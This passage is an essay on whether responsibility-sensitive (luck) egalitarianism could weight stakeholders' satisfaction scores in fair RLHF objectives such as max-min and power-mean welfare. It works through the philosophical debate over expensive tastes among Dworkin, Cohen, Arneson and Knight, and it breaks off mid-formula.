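# Responsibility-sensitive egalitarianism and chosen dissatisfaction in AI training objectives

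## What is the proposal, and what problem would it solve?

Responsibility-sensitive egalitarianism, which most philosophers call luck egalitarianism, is a family of views in political philosophy about which inequalities are unjust. On these views, people who are worse off than others through bad luck have a claim to redress, while people who are worse off through choices they are responsible for have a weaker claim or none. Philosophers developed the distinction for arguments about money, opportunity and welfare, but it could in principle be used in training AI systems, where developers have to decide how much weight to give each person's wishes when one system serves many people.

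Some researchers now train AI systems on objectives that give extra weight to whoever the system serves worst. An objective is the number that training pushes upwards. Such an objective also gives extra weight to people who made themselves hard to satisfy, and a responsibility filter would remove some of that extra weight. We can work out how much weight is at stake, and who loses out as a result, with fairly simple arithmetic.

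### From comparisons to satisfaction scores

Developers mostly learn what people want from a chatbot by asking them to compare outputs. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes its three standard steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. They then show people pairs of outputs for the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. The resulting behaviour, meaning what the system outputs for each input, is called the policy.

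The reward model usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the reward of output y, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂)).

When two outputs have equal rewards, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. When one output's reward is one point higher, the model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

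The predictions depend only on the gap between two rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves them unchanged. One person's comparisons therefore cannot reveal whether that person is less satisfied than somebody else, and researchers have to put different people's rewards on a common scale by convention. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) scores each group from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's answers to survey questions match the group's predicted answers. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026), which fits simulated robots to individual users' tastes, uses percentiles: a policy gets 0.75 for a user if its behaviour falls, on average, at the 75th percentile of a fixed pool ranked by that user's reward model.

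Any such number is a satisfaction score, and the person or group it belongs to is a stakeholder. The name is slightly misleading, because a score measures how well outputs fit the elicited preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that aggregating elicited preferences "need not track aggregate welfare or goodness".

### From many scores to one number

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward model to them. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this amounts to averaging the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. In their test on film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted short ones and hardly cared about tone. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on a group's loss from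 pooling, which is higher when the group's preferences are more distinctive or its share of the data is smaller. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds the same neglect of minorities, again in a controlled setting.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what is lost when people's preferences are pooled. Suppose a system can give one of three outputs. Half the population values them at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half at 0, ½ and 1. Pooling everyone's comparisons leaves all three outputs tied, as does averaging their values, so the system may choose an output that gives half the people nothing. A rule that considers the two halves separately and favours the worse-off half picks the middle output.

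Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy was to learn a separate reward model for each group and then train for the policy whose lowest group score is as high as possible. This is the max-min objective. Between it and the plain average lies a whole range of objectives, and one formula covers them all, the power mean:

W = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is the satisfaction score of stakeholder i, n is the number of stakeholders, and the exponent p sets how much weight badly served stakeholders get. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for reinforcement learning with many stakeholders. At p = 1, W is the average score, which economists call utilitarian welfare. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so its limit is used instead, which is the nth root of the product of the scores (Nash welfare). As p falls towards minus infinity, W approaches the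 lowest score, which is the max-min objective. All scores must be above zero, because raising zero to a negative exponent means dividing by zero.

The choice of p can reverse a decision. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which two people get either 3 and 0 or 1 and 1. Maximising the sum selects the first option, while maximising the minimum selects the second.

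Training proceeds by small improvements, so what matters in practice is how much W rises when one stakeholder's score rises slightly. Differentiating gives

∂W/∂uᵢ = (1/n) · W^(1−p) · uᵢ^(p−1).

Everything before the last factor is the same for all stakeholders, so the marginal weight of stakeholder i is proportional to uᵢ^(p−1). When p is below 1, a lower score means a larger weight.

Suppose stakeholders A and B each score 0.75 and C scores 0.25. At p = −1, the weights are proportional to 1/u², which is about 1.78 each for A and B and 16 for C. A small gain for C counts nine times as much as the same gain for A, and C holds about 82% of the total marginal weight.

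| Exponent p | W | Gain to C, relative to the same gain to A | C's share of marginal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.58 | 1 | 33% |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.52 | 3 | 60% |
| −1 | 0.45 | 9 | 82% |
| −3 | 0.35 | 81 | 98% |
| max-min limit | 0.25 | only C counts | 100% |

Now suppose developers can change the policy so that A and B each lose 0.05 and C gains 0.05. Total satisfaction falls, but at p = −1, W rises from 0.45 to about 0.48, so training would make the change. An egalitarian objective is meant to favor changes like this. Whether A and B have a complaint presumably depends on why C started at 0.25.

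### Who uses such objectives

Most of the current work starts from *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) call it the de facto framework for fairness across groups with different preferences. Its experiments used GPT-2 and a larger language model, Tulu2-7B. Zhong and colleagues note that Bakker and colleagues had already tuned language models towards consensus in 2022, using isoelastic welfare functions, which rank outcomes the same way power means do.

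They also found that the max-min method works poorly for small minorities. When they repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities, the minority had to make up roughly 20% of the population before its scores came near the majority's. Below that share, there was too little data to make the minority's reward model accurate enough to be much use. Their own version learns what the groups have in common from everybody's data, and it raised win rates by up to 20%.

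Srewa and colleagues compared averaging, the max-min rule and an adaptive rule of their own on survey questions, using three small models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The adaptive rule tracks each group's past scores and gives more weight to groups that lag. It improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over averaging, and in most configurations its overall scores were higher than the max-min rule's. If A, B and C are treated as groups with steady scores of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, the published formula, which uses only the history of the scores, gives C about 99% of the adaptive weight.

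Other recent work lets people choose the degree of egalitarianism. Kim and colleagues compute a small set of policies that comes close to the best available for every p up to 1, so that health programme staff, for example, can compare how each policy would affect different age and education groups. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive max-min protection as a special case of a rule that limits how much harm anyone may suffer. All of this is fairly new research, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between these methods and the theory of collective choice as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

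### Four ways to score 0.25

C's low score could have several histories.

C may write in a language the model handles badly. C did nothing to cause the low score and could not reasonably do anything to raise it. Kim and Choi document a similar unchosen disadvantage. Even when every user has an accurate reward model, some reward models are harder to train a policy against, and ordinary training serves those users less well. Their evidence comes from simulated robots, so it only suggests that something similar happens with language models.

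Or suppose C spent years developing an ear for strictly metrical prose, enjoyed the process, and now finds ordinary answers barely tolerable. C's dissatisfaction is real, but C brought it about on purpose.

C may be exaggerating. Here C is about as content as A but rates tolerable outputs as terrible, having noticed that low scores attract weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that people can gain by overstating how strongly they feel unless the aggregation rule prevents it. Zhong and colleagues simply assume that nobody reports strategically. (What a system could do about false reports is a large question of its own.)

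Finally, C may be clicking at random to get through the task. A reward model fitted to random ratings gives nearly the same reward to every output, so no policy can score well on it. Mukherjee and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the group with the lowest reward is the group with the highest entropy, meaning that its reward model spreads reward most evenly over the possible outputs. Random clicking produces this evenness, so it seems that a max-min objective could prioritise the stakeholder whose ratings carry the least information. This is an inference from their theorem, and they did not test it.

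In all four cases u is 0.25. The power mean depends only on scores, so C holds the same 82% of the marginal weight each time, and A and B give up the same amount. But the cases surely call for different responses. Poor service in C's language calls for a better model, while data from random clicks should be discarded. The metrical prose is the hard case, and the one philosophers have a theory about.

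### Brute luck, option luck and the filter

Luck egalitarians hold that an inequality is unjust when it reflects luck and can be just when it reflects responsible choice. The standard way of drawing this line comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. *Justice and Bad Luck*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his definitions. Option luck is "a matter of how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", where the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Buying a losing lottery ticket is an example of bad option luck. Brute luck covers risks that are not deliberate gambles in that sense, such as going blind from a genetic condition. Insurance links the two, because someone who goes blind after declining to insure against blindness on reasonable terms is worse off partly because of a gamble. On the usual version of the view, justice requires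 redress for bad brute luck but not for bad option luck, although some egalitarians would redress both.

The line between brute luck and the results of choice is often unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a farmer who must choose between a 75% chance of losing the crop to frost and a 70% chance of losing it to flood. The farmer could avoid either risk by taking the other, but a loss would still be mostly brute luck because the choice barely changes the odds. Responsibility for a bad outcome therefore seems to be a matter of degree.

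On this theory, C's language problem is brute luck. The taste for metrical prose looks more like option luck, at least if C could foresee how rarely anyone would satisfy it, though philosophers disagree about when people are responsible for their tastes at all. If a low score comes from exaggeration or careless clicking, the theory doesn't apply, because the score is a bad measurement and there is no matching disadvantage to redress.

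A responsibility filter is any rule that gives a stakeholder's dissatisfaction less weight the more responsible the stakeholder is for it. It would need a responsibility score r for each stakeholder, from 0 (the dissatisfaction is due entirely to circumstance) to 1 (the stakeholder is fully responsible). If C's dissatisfaction is due to language, r is 0 and C keeps the full 82% weight. If it is due to a cultivated taste, r is higher and the weight falls by an amount that depends on which of several formulas the developers choose.

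This would depart from the power mean, which has symmetry as one of its axioms, meaning that swapping two people's scores leaves W unchanged. With a filter, W would also depend on whose score was low. The proposal also addresses questions that current methods deliberately leave open. Zhong and colleagues assume that the parties' weights, and which preferences are admissible at all, are decided outside their method.

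### Has anyone built one?

No one appears to have applied a responsibility filter to stakeholder satisfaction. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviewed how computer scientists had put ethical principles into operation and found no example for luck egalitarianism. But the review covered only 60 papers, with the last search in May 2022, and it excluded work on fairness in specific machine-learning methods. Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 also found no such filter. They did not cover news or company pages, so an unpublicised one could exist.

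The excluded field does contain closely related work. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) brought luck egalitarianism into the debate over predictive algorithms and called separating chosen from unchosen inequalities "a tricky prospect". *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) gave a formal definition, following the economist John Roemer. The definition ranks people by effort only against others in the same circumstances, and requires that people of equal rank face the same distribution of outcomes. The paper's example uses years of education as the measure of effort and gender as the circumstance. A woman and a man who hold the same rank within their own gender should have the same job prospects, even if he has more years of schooling. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) treats Roemer's version as one that programmers can implement, which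 qualifies the 2022 finding considerably.

*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) is the closest later attempt. It measures effort by multiplying a person's "inertia", meaning disadvantage beyond their control such as childhood poverty, by the change over time in a feature relevant to the task. An experiment with lay participants, on criminal justice and personal finance, gave evidence that the second factor matches what people think is fair.

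*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) applied a similar idea to money. Players with unequal endowments paid into a common fund, and one of the payout rules, called liberal egalitarian, rewarded players according to how much they contributed relative to what they started with. Poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, while the richest player's contributions stayed flat.

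Researchers who have built egalitarian principles into the agents themselves have tended to leave out responsibility. The agents in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) learn to improve the position of the worst off, regardless of why those agents are worst off. In their societies, the worst off fared better and there was less disparity than in societies of baseline agents.

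One practical reason nobody has applied the idea to satisfaction scores may be a lack of data. An employer can look up years of education, and a game can record what each player paid in, but a reward model fitted to C's comparisons contains no record of how C's preferences formed.

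## When is a person responsible for being hard to satisfy?

Philosophers have disagreed since at least the early 1980s about whether the history of a preference should matter. A preference is an expensive taste if it makes a person need more than others to reach the same level of satisfaction, and C's taste for metrical prose seems to be one. Some philosophers would compensate C for it and others wouldn't, and one of the main participants in the debate changed his mind.

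### Champagne tastes

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, asked what egalitarians should want people to have equal amounts of. One candidate is welfare, which would mean that a society should move resources between people until no further transfer would make their welfare more equal. This is attractive because resources are only worth having for what people get out of them. It also explains why a blind person has a claim to more money than a sighted one. But someone who needs champagne to be as content as a beer drinker would then have a claim to more money too, and most people find that unfair.

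Dworkin imagined a wealthy father drawing up a will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, and one is a sculptor who works in expensive materials. A father who wanted to equalise his children's welfare would have to consider leaving extra money to all three. Yet the sculptor's claim seems weaker than the blind child's and stronger than the playboy's.

Dworkin also distinguished welfare as a conscious state, such as enjoyment, from welfare as success in fulfilling one's preferences. A satisfaction score is closer to the second, so his complaint applies fairly directly to the max-min objective. Because the objective uses only scores, it gives the same priority to a person who wants champagne as to one who needs a wheelchair if their scores are equal.

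Dworkin proposed equalising resources instead. *The Resources of Liberal Equality* (Clayton, 2000) explains his test for equality, which is whether anyone would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to their own. Dworkin's best-known character, Louis, has taught himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs before he is as content as other people. If Louis has the same money as everyone else, he has no reason to prefer another person's bundle, so he gets nothing extra. Dworkin holds Louis responsible for his tastes and ambitions because they are part of him as a person, but thinks society should do something about disabilities and missing talents because they are part of a person's circumstances.

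Dworkin made one exception, for cravings that people would rather be without because they get in the way of the life they want. He counted such a craving as a handicap, which can justify compensation. He later gave the example of a person who can't bear tap water, sees no good reason for the aversion and would happily lose it. So Dworkin's test is whether people identify with their tastes now, regardless of how they acquired them.

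### From identification to choice

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agreed with Dworkin that Louis should get nothing extra but rejected his reason. Cohen thought Louis had a weak claim because he chose to develop his taste. In Cohen's example of unchosen tastes, Paul loves photography but can't afford it, while Fred loves fishing and can afford it. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. Dworkin has to say that nothing is wrong, since Paul could go fishing as easily as Fred. Cohen thought egalitarians should subsidise Paul's photography.

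Richard Arneson reached a similar view independently in the same year. He proposed equality of opportunity for welfare, which permits unequal welfare when the difference reflects people's choices. Cohen preferred a broader version, equal access to advantage, where advantage includes welfare and resources. On either view, society compensates people for expensive tastes only if they could not help having them.

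The two views differ over Jude, another character Dworkin invented. Jude began with very modest desires, then read Hemingway and cultivated a love of bullfights. He now needs more money than before, but still less than most people need to be equally content. Arneson's principle would keep Jude poor, because he could have stayed easier to please. Cohen saw no injustice in paying for Jude's trips to Spain. A responsibility filter would need a rule for such cases. Someone who could have scored 0.95 but cultivated tastes that lowered their score to 0.75 is responsible for the 0.20 loss, though they are no worse off than A or B.

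Cohen also objected to the exception for cravings. Some people in the grip of a craving are too unreflective to wish it away, and it seems unfair to refuse them help for that. Paul regrets that photography costs so much, but he probably doesn't wish to stop loving it. Cohen also suspected that Dworkin would be less sympathetic to a music lover with a painful craving who had ignored a wise teacher's warning not to develop it, which suggests that Dworkin's sympathy depended on choice all along. Finally, Cohen thought that someone who had innocently acquired an expensive taste should get a free therapy to remove it if they wanted the therapy, whether or not they would miss the taste.

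T. M. Scanlon had already argued in 1975 that the choice itself matters little. People can come to the same interest through a deliberate decision or through chance encounters, and he thought their claim on others was equally strong either way. But the possibility of choice does show that they might never have had the interest. Scanlon concluded that such interests are peripheral, however much they matter to the people who have them, and that peripheral interests do not support urgent claims. On this account, people with a taste for plovers' eggs have a weak claim because of what the taste is for.

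Cohen replied by comparing two people who have the same expensive interest and can no longer get rid of it. One developed it on purpose, knowing exactly what it would cost, and the other acquired it by chance. He thought we might help the first out of charity, but that it is much easier to say justice requires helping the second. He also doubted that an interest must be peripheral just because some people lack it, and gave religion as a counterexample.

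Cohen's pair seems to show that choice matters when everything else is equal, but it doesn't show that only choice matters. Cohen also accepted that someone has to judge objectively what counts as an advantage. This is a problem for any filter based only on responsibility. If C had grown up with a taste for metrical prose, r would be 0, just as it is for a stakeholder whose language the model handles badly. Most people would surely want developers to improve the model's handling of that language first.

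### Steak and hamburgers

Choosing a taste is different from choosing to have an expensive one. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, illustrates the difference with Steve and Harry, who have £10 each. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a £10 steak and 1 from a £2 hamburger, while Harry gets 1 from the steak and 10 from the hamburger. Steve can therefore reach 10 units and Harry can reach 50. Steve used to have Harry's taste and deliberately changed it.

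Someone who cares only about equal wealth would find no injustice, because Steve and Harry have £10 each. A welfare egalitarian would want to compensate Steve, because his welfare is 10 and Harry's is 50. Dworkin would ask whether Steve now wishes he had Harry's taste. On Cohen's 1989 view, it matters that Steve brought about the change himself.

Knight then adds that steaks also cost £2 when Steve changed his taste, and that he could not reasonably have expected the price to rise. At the old price, £10 would have bought him five steaks and 50 units of welfare, the same as Harry, so the entire gap of 40 units comes from the price rise. Dworkin later called bad luck in having a taste "bad preference luck" and bad luck in how much it costs "bad price luck". Steve has had only bad price luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, taken from Arneson, in which someone learns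 to love leisure driving while petrol is cheap and the price then soars.

In his 2004 essay *Expensive Taste Rides Again*, Cohen said that responsibility for the expense was what mattered, and that he had made this abundantly clear in 1989. Knight disagrees that it was so clear, although Cohen did sympathize in the earlier article with a person whose taste later became expensive for unforeseeable reasons. Steve would have no claim if he had known that the price would probably rise and had gambled that it wouldn't.

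### Tastes that come from conviction

Cohen also made a much larger change in the 2004 essay by distinguishing brute tastes, which involve no judgment that their object is valuable, from judgmental tastes, which do. His own liking for Diet Coke was brute, since he didn't particularly approve of it. Someone who loves difficult music because they think it is better music has a judgmental taste. Cohen no longer thought that people should pay for an expensive judgmental taste just because they chose to develop it or could now train themselves out of it. Expecting them to give it up would mean asking them, in a phrase Knight quotes, "to accept an alienation from what is deep in them".

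Cohen's later view is almost the reverse of Dworkin's. Dworkin holds people responsible for a taste because they identify with it, while the later Cohen thinks this identification makes the taste's expense bad luck.

As Knight reads Cohen, people who believed something was valuable before they learned to love it could not reasonably have been expected to avoid developing the taste. People who developed the taste without that belief and came to admire it only afterwards don't have this excuse. If C trained an ear for metrical prose because C believed it was the best prose, the later Cohen would want C compensated. Cohen would not have this reason for compensation if C came to believe it only after the training.

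The revision also seems to entitle Louis, whose extravagance started the dispute, to compensation. In *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, Kaplow (2006) quotes Dworkin's original description, where Dworkin accepts that people often acquire tastes carelessly, on a whim or by mistake, but assumes that someone who deliberately cultivates a taste is trying to make his life better. That is a value judgment, so Louis's taste looks judgmental. Cohen hinted that he would still refuse to compensate people who develop expensive tastes out of snobbery, or who gamble on being able to afford them and lose. Knight finds this puzzling, because snobs and gamblers act on value judgments too.

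Cohen had a better answer to the snob than Knight acknowledges. In response to Scanlon's objection about religious guilt, he added in 1989 that people have no claim to compensation for a burden they would not choose to be without. A snob who likes claret because it is expensive wants the expense, and so has no claim. The exception for the losing gambler is harder to justify, because he did not want to lose.

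### Could anyone choose a brute taste?

If society compensates people for unchosen tastes and for tastes chosen from conviction, the tastes it does not compensate are almost all chosen brute tastes. Knight argues that hardly anyone could have such a taste.

Suppose Jerry has a chosen brute taste for Diet Coke. If his parents brought him up to like it, or a hypnotist implanted the liking, then he didn't choose it. If he set out to acquire it, he must have seen something good in it, or his behaviour makes no sense. So he must have tried the drink for some other reason, perhaps curiosity, and got hooked. But if he was curious, he judged that it was worth finding out what it tasted like, and he could only have refused it by going against his own judgment. The same is true if Jerry has decided to live as a free spirit, or if he makes his choices by rolling dice, since he must think dice are a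 good way to choose.

The only remaining case is a thoroughly impulsive Jerry, who has never thought of acting differently. Knight thinks it would be even less reasonable to hold him responsible. Some people might also have expensive tastes that they could drop without any sacrifice, but such tastes barely exist, and refusing to drop one would presumably reflect a value judgment as well. Cohen's position therefore comes very close to equality of welfare, which has the familiar problem of subsidizing a taste for champagne.

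Kaplow strengthens part of this argument by observing that people normally have a reason to develop cheap tastes and avoid expensive ones, since a cheaper taste by definition gives them more satisfaction from the same resources. Only a system that fully equalised welfare would make them indifferent. People who deliberately cultivate an expensive taste are therefore usually acting against one of their own interests, and a conviction that the thing is worth it would explain why.

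But Knight's argument depends on counting every value judgment equally, which seems wrong. Cohen wanted to protect what is deep in people. Curiosity about a fizzy drink isn't deep, and someone who ignores it is hardly alienated from themselves. If the excuse is only as strong as the conviction, people remain largely responsible for many of their tastes, and the near-collapse doesn't happen. Knight considers a sliding scale like this but points out that it isn't Cohen's view, since Cohen seems to assume that identification is always strong.

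Knight suggests that conviction might reduce a person's responsibility for a taste, but doesn't insist that it does. If it does, the person is less responsible the stronger their judgment was and the more painful it would have been to act against it. How much less would depend on whether they knew how hard the taste would be to satisfy, how other people with similar convictions and information behave, and which account of free will is correct. This approach is useful to someone designing a filter because conviction can lower r without a separate rule for exempting people.

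### Nobody chooses all the way down

Dworkin had his own argument that the choice-based view collapses into equality of welfare, and it worked against Cohen's position even before the revision. As Clayton reports it, Louis cultivated his taste because of a deeper conviction, which he didn't choose. If people should bear only the disadvantages they have caused by choice, and every taste ultimately rests on something unchosen, then nobody should bear any disadvantage.

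Knight records Cohen's reply that the choice-based view and equality of welfare would still differ in principle even if every expensive taste were unchosen. The choice-based view would compensate everyone only because nobody had in fact chosen their expensive tastes, while equality of welfare would compensate them whether or not they had. The reply is sound, but it doesn't help with a filter, because r would then be 0 for every stakeholder and the filter would do nothing.

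Cohen gave a more useful answer in his 1989 article, where he wrote that no aspect of anyone's situation is wholly due to genuine choice, and that a choice can be more or less genuine. Information is one thing that makes a choice more genuine, so the more people knew about what they were getting into, the less they have to complain about. Louis knew what claret cost, wherever his deeper convictions came from. The regress argument would also excuse people from the results of their gambles, since nobody fully chooses their attitude to risk either, yet Dworkin still holds people to those results.

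Dworkin relied mainly on a different argument. He thought it would be "bizarre" for people to ask for compensation because they'd had the bad luck to find Mozart more interesting than hip-hop. Clayton develops this into a test, under which people can claim to be worse off than someone else because of a taste only if they would prefer the other person's taste. For example, Michael and David both like football until Michael acquires a more expensive taste for cricket. The new taste leaves him with less welfare, but he is delighted to have it. It would be odd for Michael to demand money from David to make up for what he considers his good fortune.

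Michael's case is persuasive, but it is about preference luck. Cohen had already pointed out that people who love Alban Berg's music regret that it is expensive to hear, not that they love it. The expense isn't part of what makes the music good. Paul wouldn't swap his love of photography for Fred's love of fishing, but he would like photography to be as cheap as fishing.

Dworkin's answer, in Clayton's account, is that other people's preferences are among the facts that determine what is fair, not resources that society should share out fairly. If photography is expensive because few people want to take pictures, that is just a fact about the world Paul lives in. So the disagreement about expensive tastes is largely about whether a price set by other people's wants is part of someone's circumstances.

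### Five cases

The table shows who would compensate a person in five situations. Scanlon's answer would be much the same in all of them, since he thought the strength of a claim depends on the importance of the interest. He allowed only that history might matter when someone wants help getting rid of an obsession.

| How the person came to have the expensive taste | Dworkin | Arneson and Cohen, 1989 | Cohen, 2004 | Knight's suggestion |
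|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchosen, and the person regrets it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unchosen, and the person endorses it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cultivated at known cost, without conviction | No, unless the person now wants rid of it | No | No | No, but hardly anyone fits the case |
| Cultivated while cheap, unforeseeably costly later | No, unless the person now wants rid of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
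| Cultivated from conviction, at known cost | No | No | Yes, except perhaps for snobs and gamblers | Perhaps in part |

Everyone gives the same answer only for the first row. C is most likely in one of the last two. If C knew the cost and acted from conviction, r would be at or near 1 on Dworkin's view and Cohen's 1989 view, in effect 0 on Cohen's 2004 view, and somewhere between on Knight's suggestion. These views differ on r even when the facts about C are the same, so better data could not settle the question.

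Developers would also need different information under each view. To apply Dworkin's filter, they would need to know whether C endorses the taste today. For Cohen's original filter, they would need to know how C acquired it, and for his revised one, C's reasons at the time. Developers who care about price luck would also need to know what the taste cost then and what C could have expected it to cost later.

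### What a taste costs in a shared system

When one system serves many people, a taste burdens others if satisfying it lowers their satisfaction. We can define the burden as the total satisfaction that others lose for each unit the stakeholder gains. In the earlier example, A and B each lost 0.05 so that C could gain 0.05 from metrical prose, so the burden of C's taste is 2.

Suppose B comes to love metrical prose as well. With the same policy change, A now loses 0.05 and B gains 0.05, so the others lose nothing overall and the price falls to 0. Or suppose seven more people with A's tastes join the original three stakeholders. Nine people now lose 0.05 each for C's gain, and the price is 9. C's taste is the same in all three situations.

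Under the power mean at p = −1, a small gain for C counts nine times as much as the same gain for A. The break-even point is therefore a loss of nine units to the others for each unit C gains. Training will favour C when the loss is smaller and the others when it is larger. A responsibility filter would lower this break-even point.

Kaplow notes that in a market, extra demand for something can raise its price, because supply is limited, or lower it, because producers can make it more cheaply in bulk. Plovers' eggs are presumably an example of scarcity. Cohen used economies of scale to explain why fishing might be cheap and photography expensive. Styles of writing are more like photography, since one person's enjoyment of metrical prose doesn't use any of it up.

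In the film-review experiments, the smallest minorities did badly for lack of data, which is some evidence of economies of scale in training. A stakeholder with a rare taste can therefore get poor service because too few people share it, even when serving that taste would make nobody else worse off.

How much others must give up to satisfy C also depends on the model. If its training text included plenty of good metrical prose, the model may be able to produce it on request without changing what A and B see. If the text included almost none, developers might have to devote a lot of training to C's taste, and the model might get worse at other things. If the system can identify C from a prompt, it can use one style for C and another for everyone else. Others then give up almost nothing, and it hardly matters who is responsible for C's taste.

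C could have foreseen only some of this. Perhaps C began training an ear for prose twenty years ago, before today's chatbots existed. C could have known then that the taste was rare and that rare tastes are often hard to satisfy, but not who else would use the system, which texts it would be trained on, whether it would adapt to individual users, or how its developers would combine everyone's scores. Most users don't know these things today, and the answers can change with the next model.

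If what counts is responsibility for how hard the taste is to satisfy, r should reflect the share of the shortfall that C could reasonably have expected. Suppose C would have scored 0.75 without the taste, a sensible person would have expected the taste to lower this to 0.65, and the actual score is 0.25. C foreseeably gave up 0.10 and lost another 0.40 through bad luck, because the taste proved harder to satisfy than expected. So r is 0.10 out of 0.50, or 0.2, even though C chose the taste freely and on purpose. It would be higher for someone who took up metrical prose after seeing how badly the system wrote it and who expected no improvement. It would also be higher for someone who wants a style only because other people dislike it, since the burden on others is then part of the attraction.

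Dworkin would reject this calculation because he doesn't think people should be compensated for what other people happen to like. But his reason for making people live with prices assumes that they can see those prices and that everyone entered the market with the same purchasing power. In a passage Cohen quotes, people form their ambitions "with a sense of their cost to others", starting from an assumed equality of economic power. Nobody announced C's price, and it depends partly on which texts developers could get hold of. People had very unequal chances to contribute to those texts. So C may not have to accept the contents of the training data as given, even if C has to accept other people's tastes that way.

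## How could the discount be written into a training objective?

Suppose developers have agreed on a theory of responsibility and calculated a responsibility score for C. The score has no effect until a formula in the objective uses it. Even if everyone agrees that C is fully responsible, one formula can remove C's influence on training completely, while another can leave it unchanged.

### A weaker claim to help

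Arneson's 1989 principle was close to all or nothing, since people who could have avoided a disadvantage had no claim to compensation for it. He came to think this was too harsh. In *Description of Research*, he admits that the principle could not be defended against the case of Bert, a young man invented by the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Bert is in serious trouble because of his own bad choice, though he was also very unlucky with the risk he took. Giving him extra help would mean taking from others part of their fair share under the principle. But it would take little from them and do a lot of good, and without it his life will go very badly.

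Arneson (1999) defended a view he called responsibility-catering prioritarianism against the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of luck egalitarianism. On this view, responsibility weakens a claim without cancelling it. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Arneson added that it matters less the more responsible the recipient is for being badly off.

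Arneson gives the example of two people who gamble for high stakes, leaving the loser with poor prospects. A third person is just as badly off through sheer bad luck. Arneson thinks it is better to give a small benefit to the third person than to the losing gambler. Someone who agrees can still think the gambler should come before somebody who is doing well.

In another of Arneson's cases, a park rescue team can carry out only one of three missions, all with equal risks and benefits. It can save schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard, experienced climbers who chose a dangerous route, or tourists who ignored the rangers' warnings and got drunk on the way. The park is about to close, so the decision can't influence future visitors. Arneson assumes that the climbers and the tourists have weaker claims than the children. But he also thinks that dying in childhood is worse than dying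 later, which alone would favour the children, so the example would isolate responsibility better if everyone were an adult.

One way to turn the view into a formula is to multiply three factors:

value of a small gain to stakeholder i = size of the gain × uᵢ^(p−1) × k(rᵢ)

The middle factor is the priority that the power mean already gives to low scores. The last factor is a discount that equals 1 when r is 0 and falls as r rises. Arneson doesn't supply the numbers, but he says a full theory would need an account of responsibility and weights for the three elements, and that in practice institutions would have to rely on proxies for all of this. He also wasn't fully committed to the discount. *Egalitarianism and Responsibility* (Arneson, 1999) argues for either plain prioritarianism or a mixed view that also favours the more responsible and deserving.

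His version also holds that imposing a loss on well-off people is less bad if they aren't responsible for being well off, which the responsibility filter defined so far leaves out. A and B probably owe much of their 0.75 to luck, since they happen to like prose that models write easily. If developers discount C's claim because C chose the taste, it seems inconsistent not to discount A's and B's losses too. Halving the weight of A and B would double C's weight relative to theirs, which could undo much of the discount on C's claim.

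### Leaving C out

The simplest filter drops a stakeholder from the average once r passes some threshold. Zhong and colleagues' method takes the set of parties as given, so developers could apply the filter before training and leave the algorithm unchanged.

With C removed, W is 0.75 at every value of p. C's marginal weight is zero, so training would accept any loss to C in return for a tiny gain to A. Removing C goes well beyond Arneson's view, on which the climbers still have a claim to rescue. It also ignores interests that have nothing to do with C's taste. C's score presumably reflects whether answers are accurate as well as whether they scan, and a fondness for metre doesn't make C responsible for wrong answers.

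A threshold also gives similar people very different weights. If the threshold is 0.5, someone with an r of 0.49 keeps the full 82% of the marginal weight and someone with an r of 0.51 gets none. Excluding ratings makes sense when people click at random, but C's ratings contain plenty of information about what C wants.

### Giving C a smaller weight

The most direct reading of Arneson's view gives each stakeholder a weight. Pardeshi and colleagues work with the weighted version of the power mean:

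W = (Σ wᵢuᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and equal weights give back the ordinary formula. Differentiating shows that the marginal weight of stakeholder i is now proportional to wᵢuᵢ^(p−1). Since A's score is three times C's, a small gain to C counts for

(w_C / w_A) × 3^(1−p)

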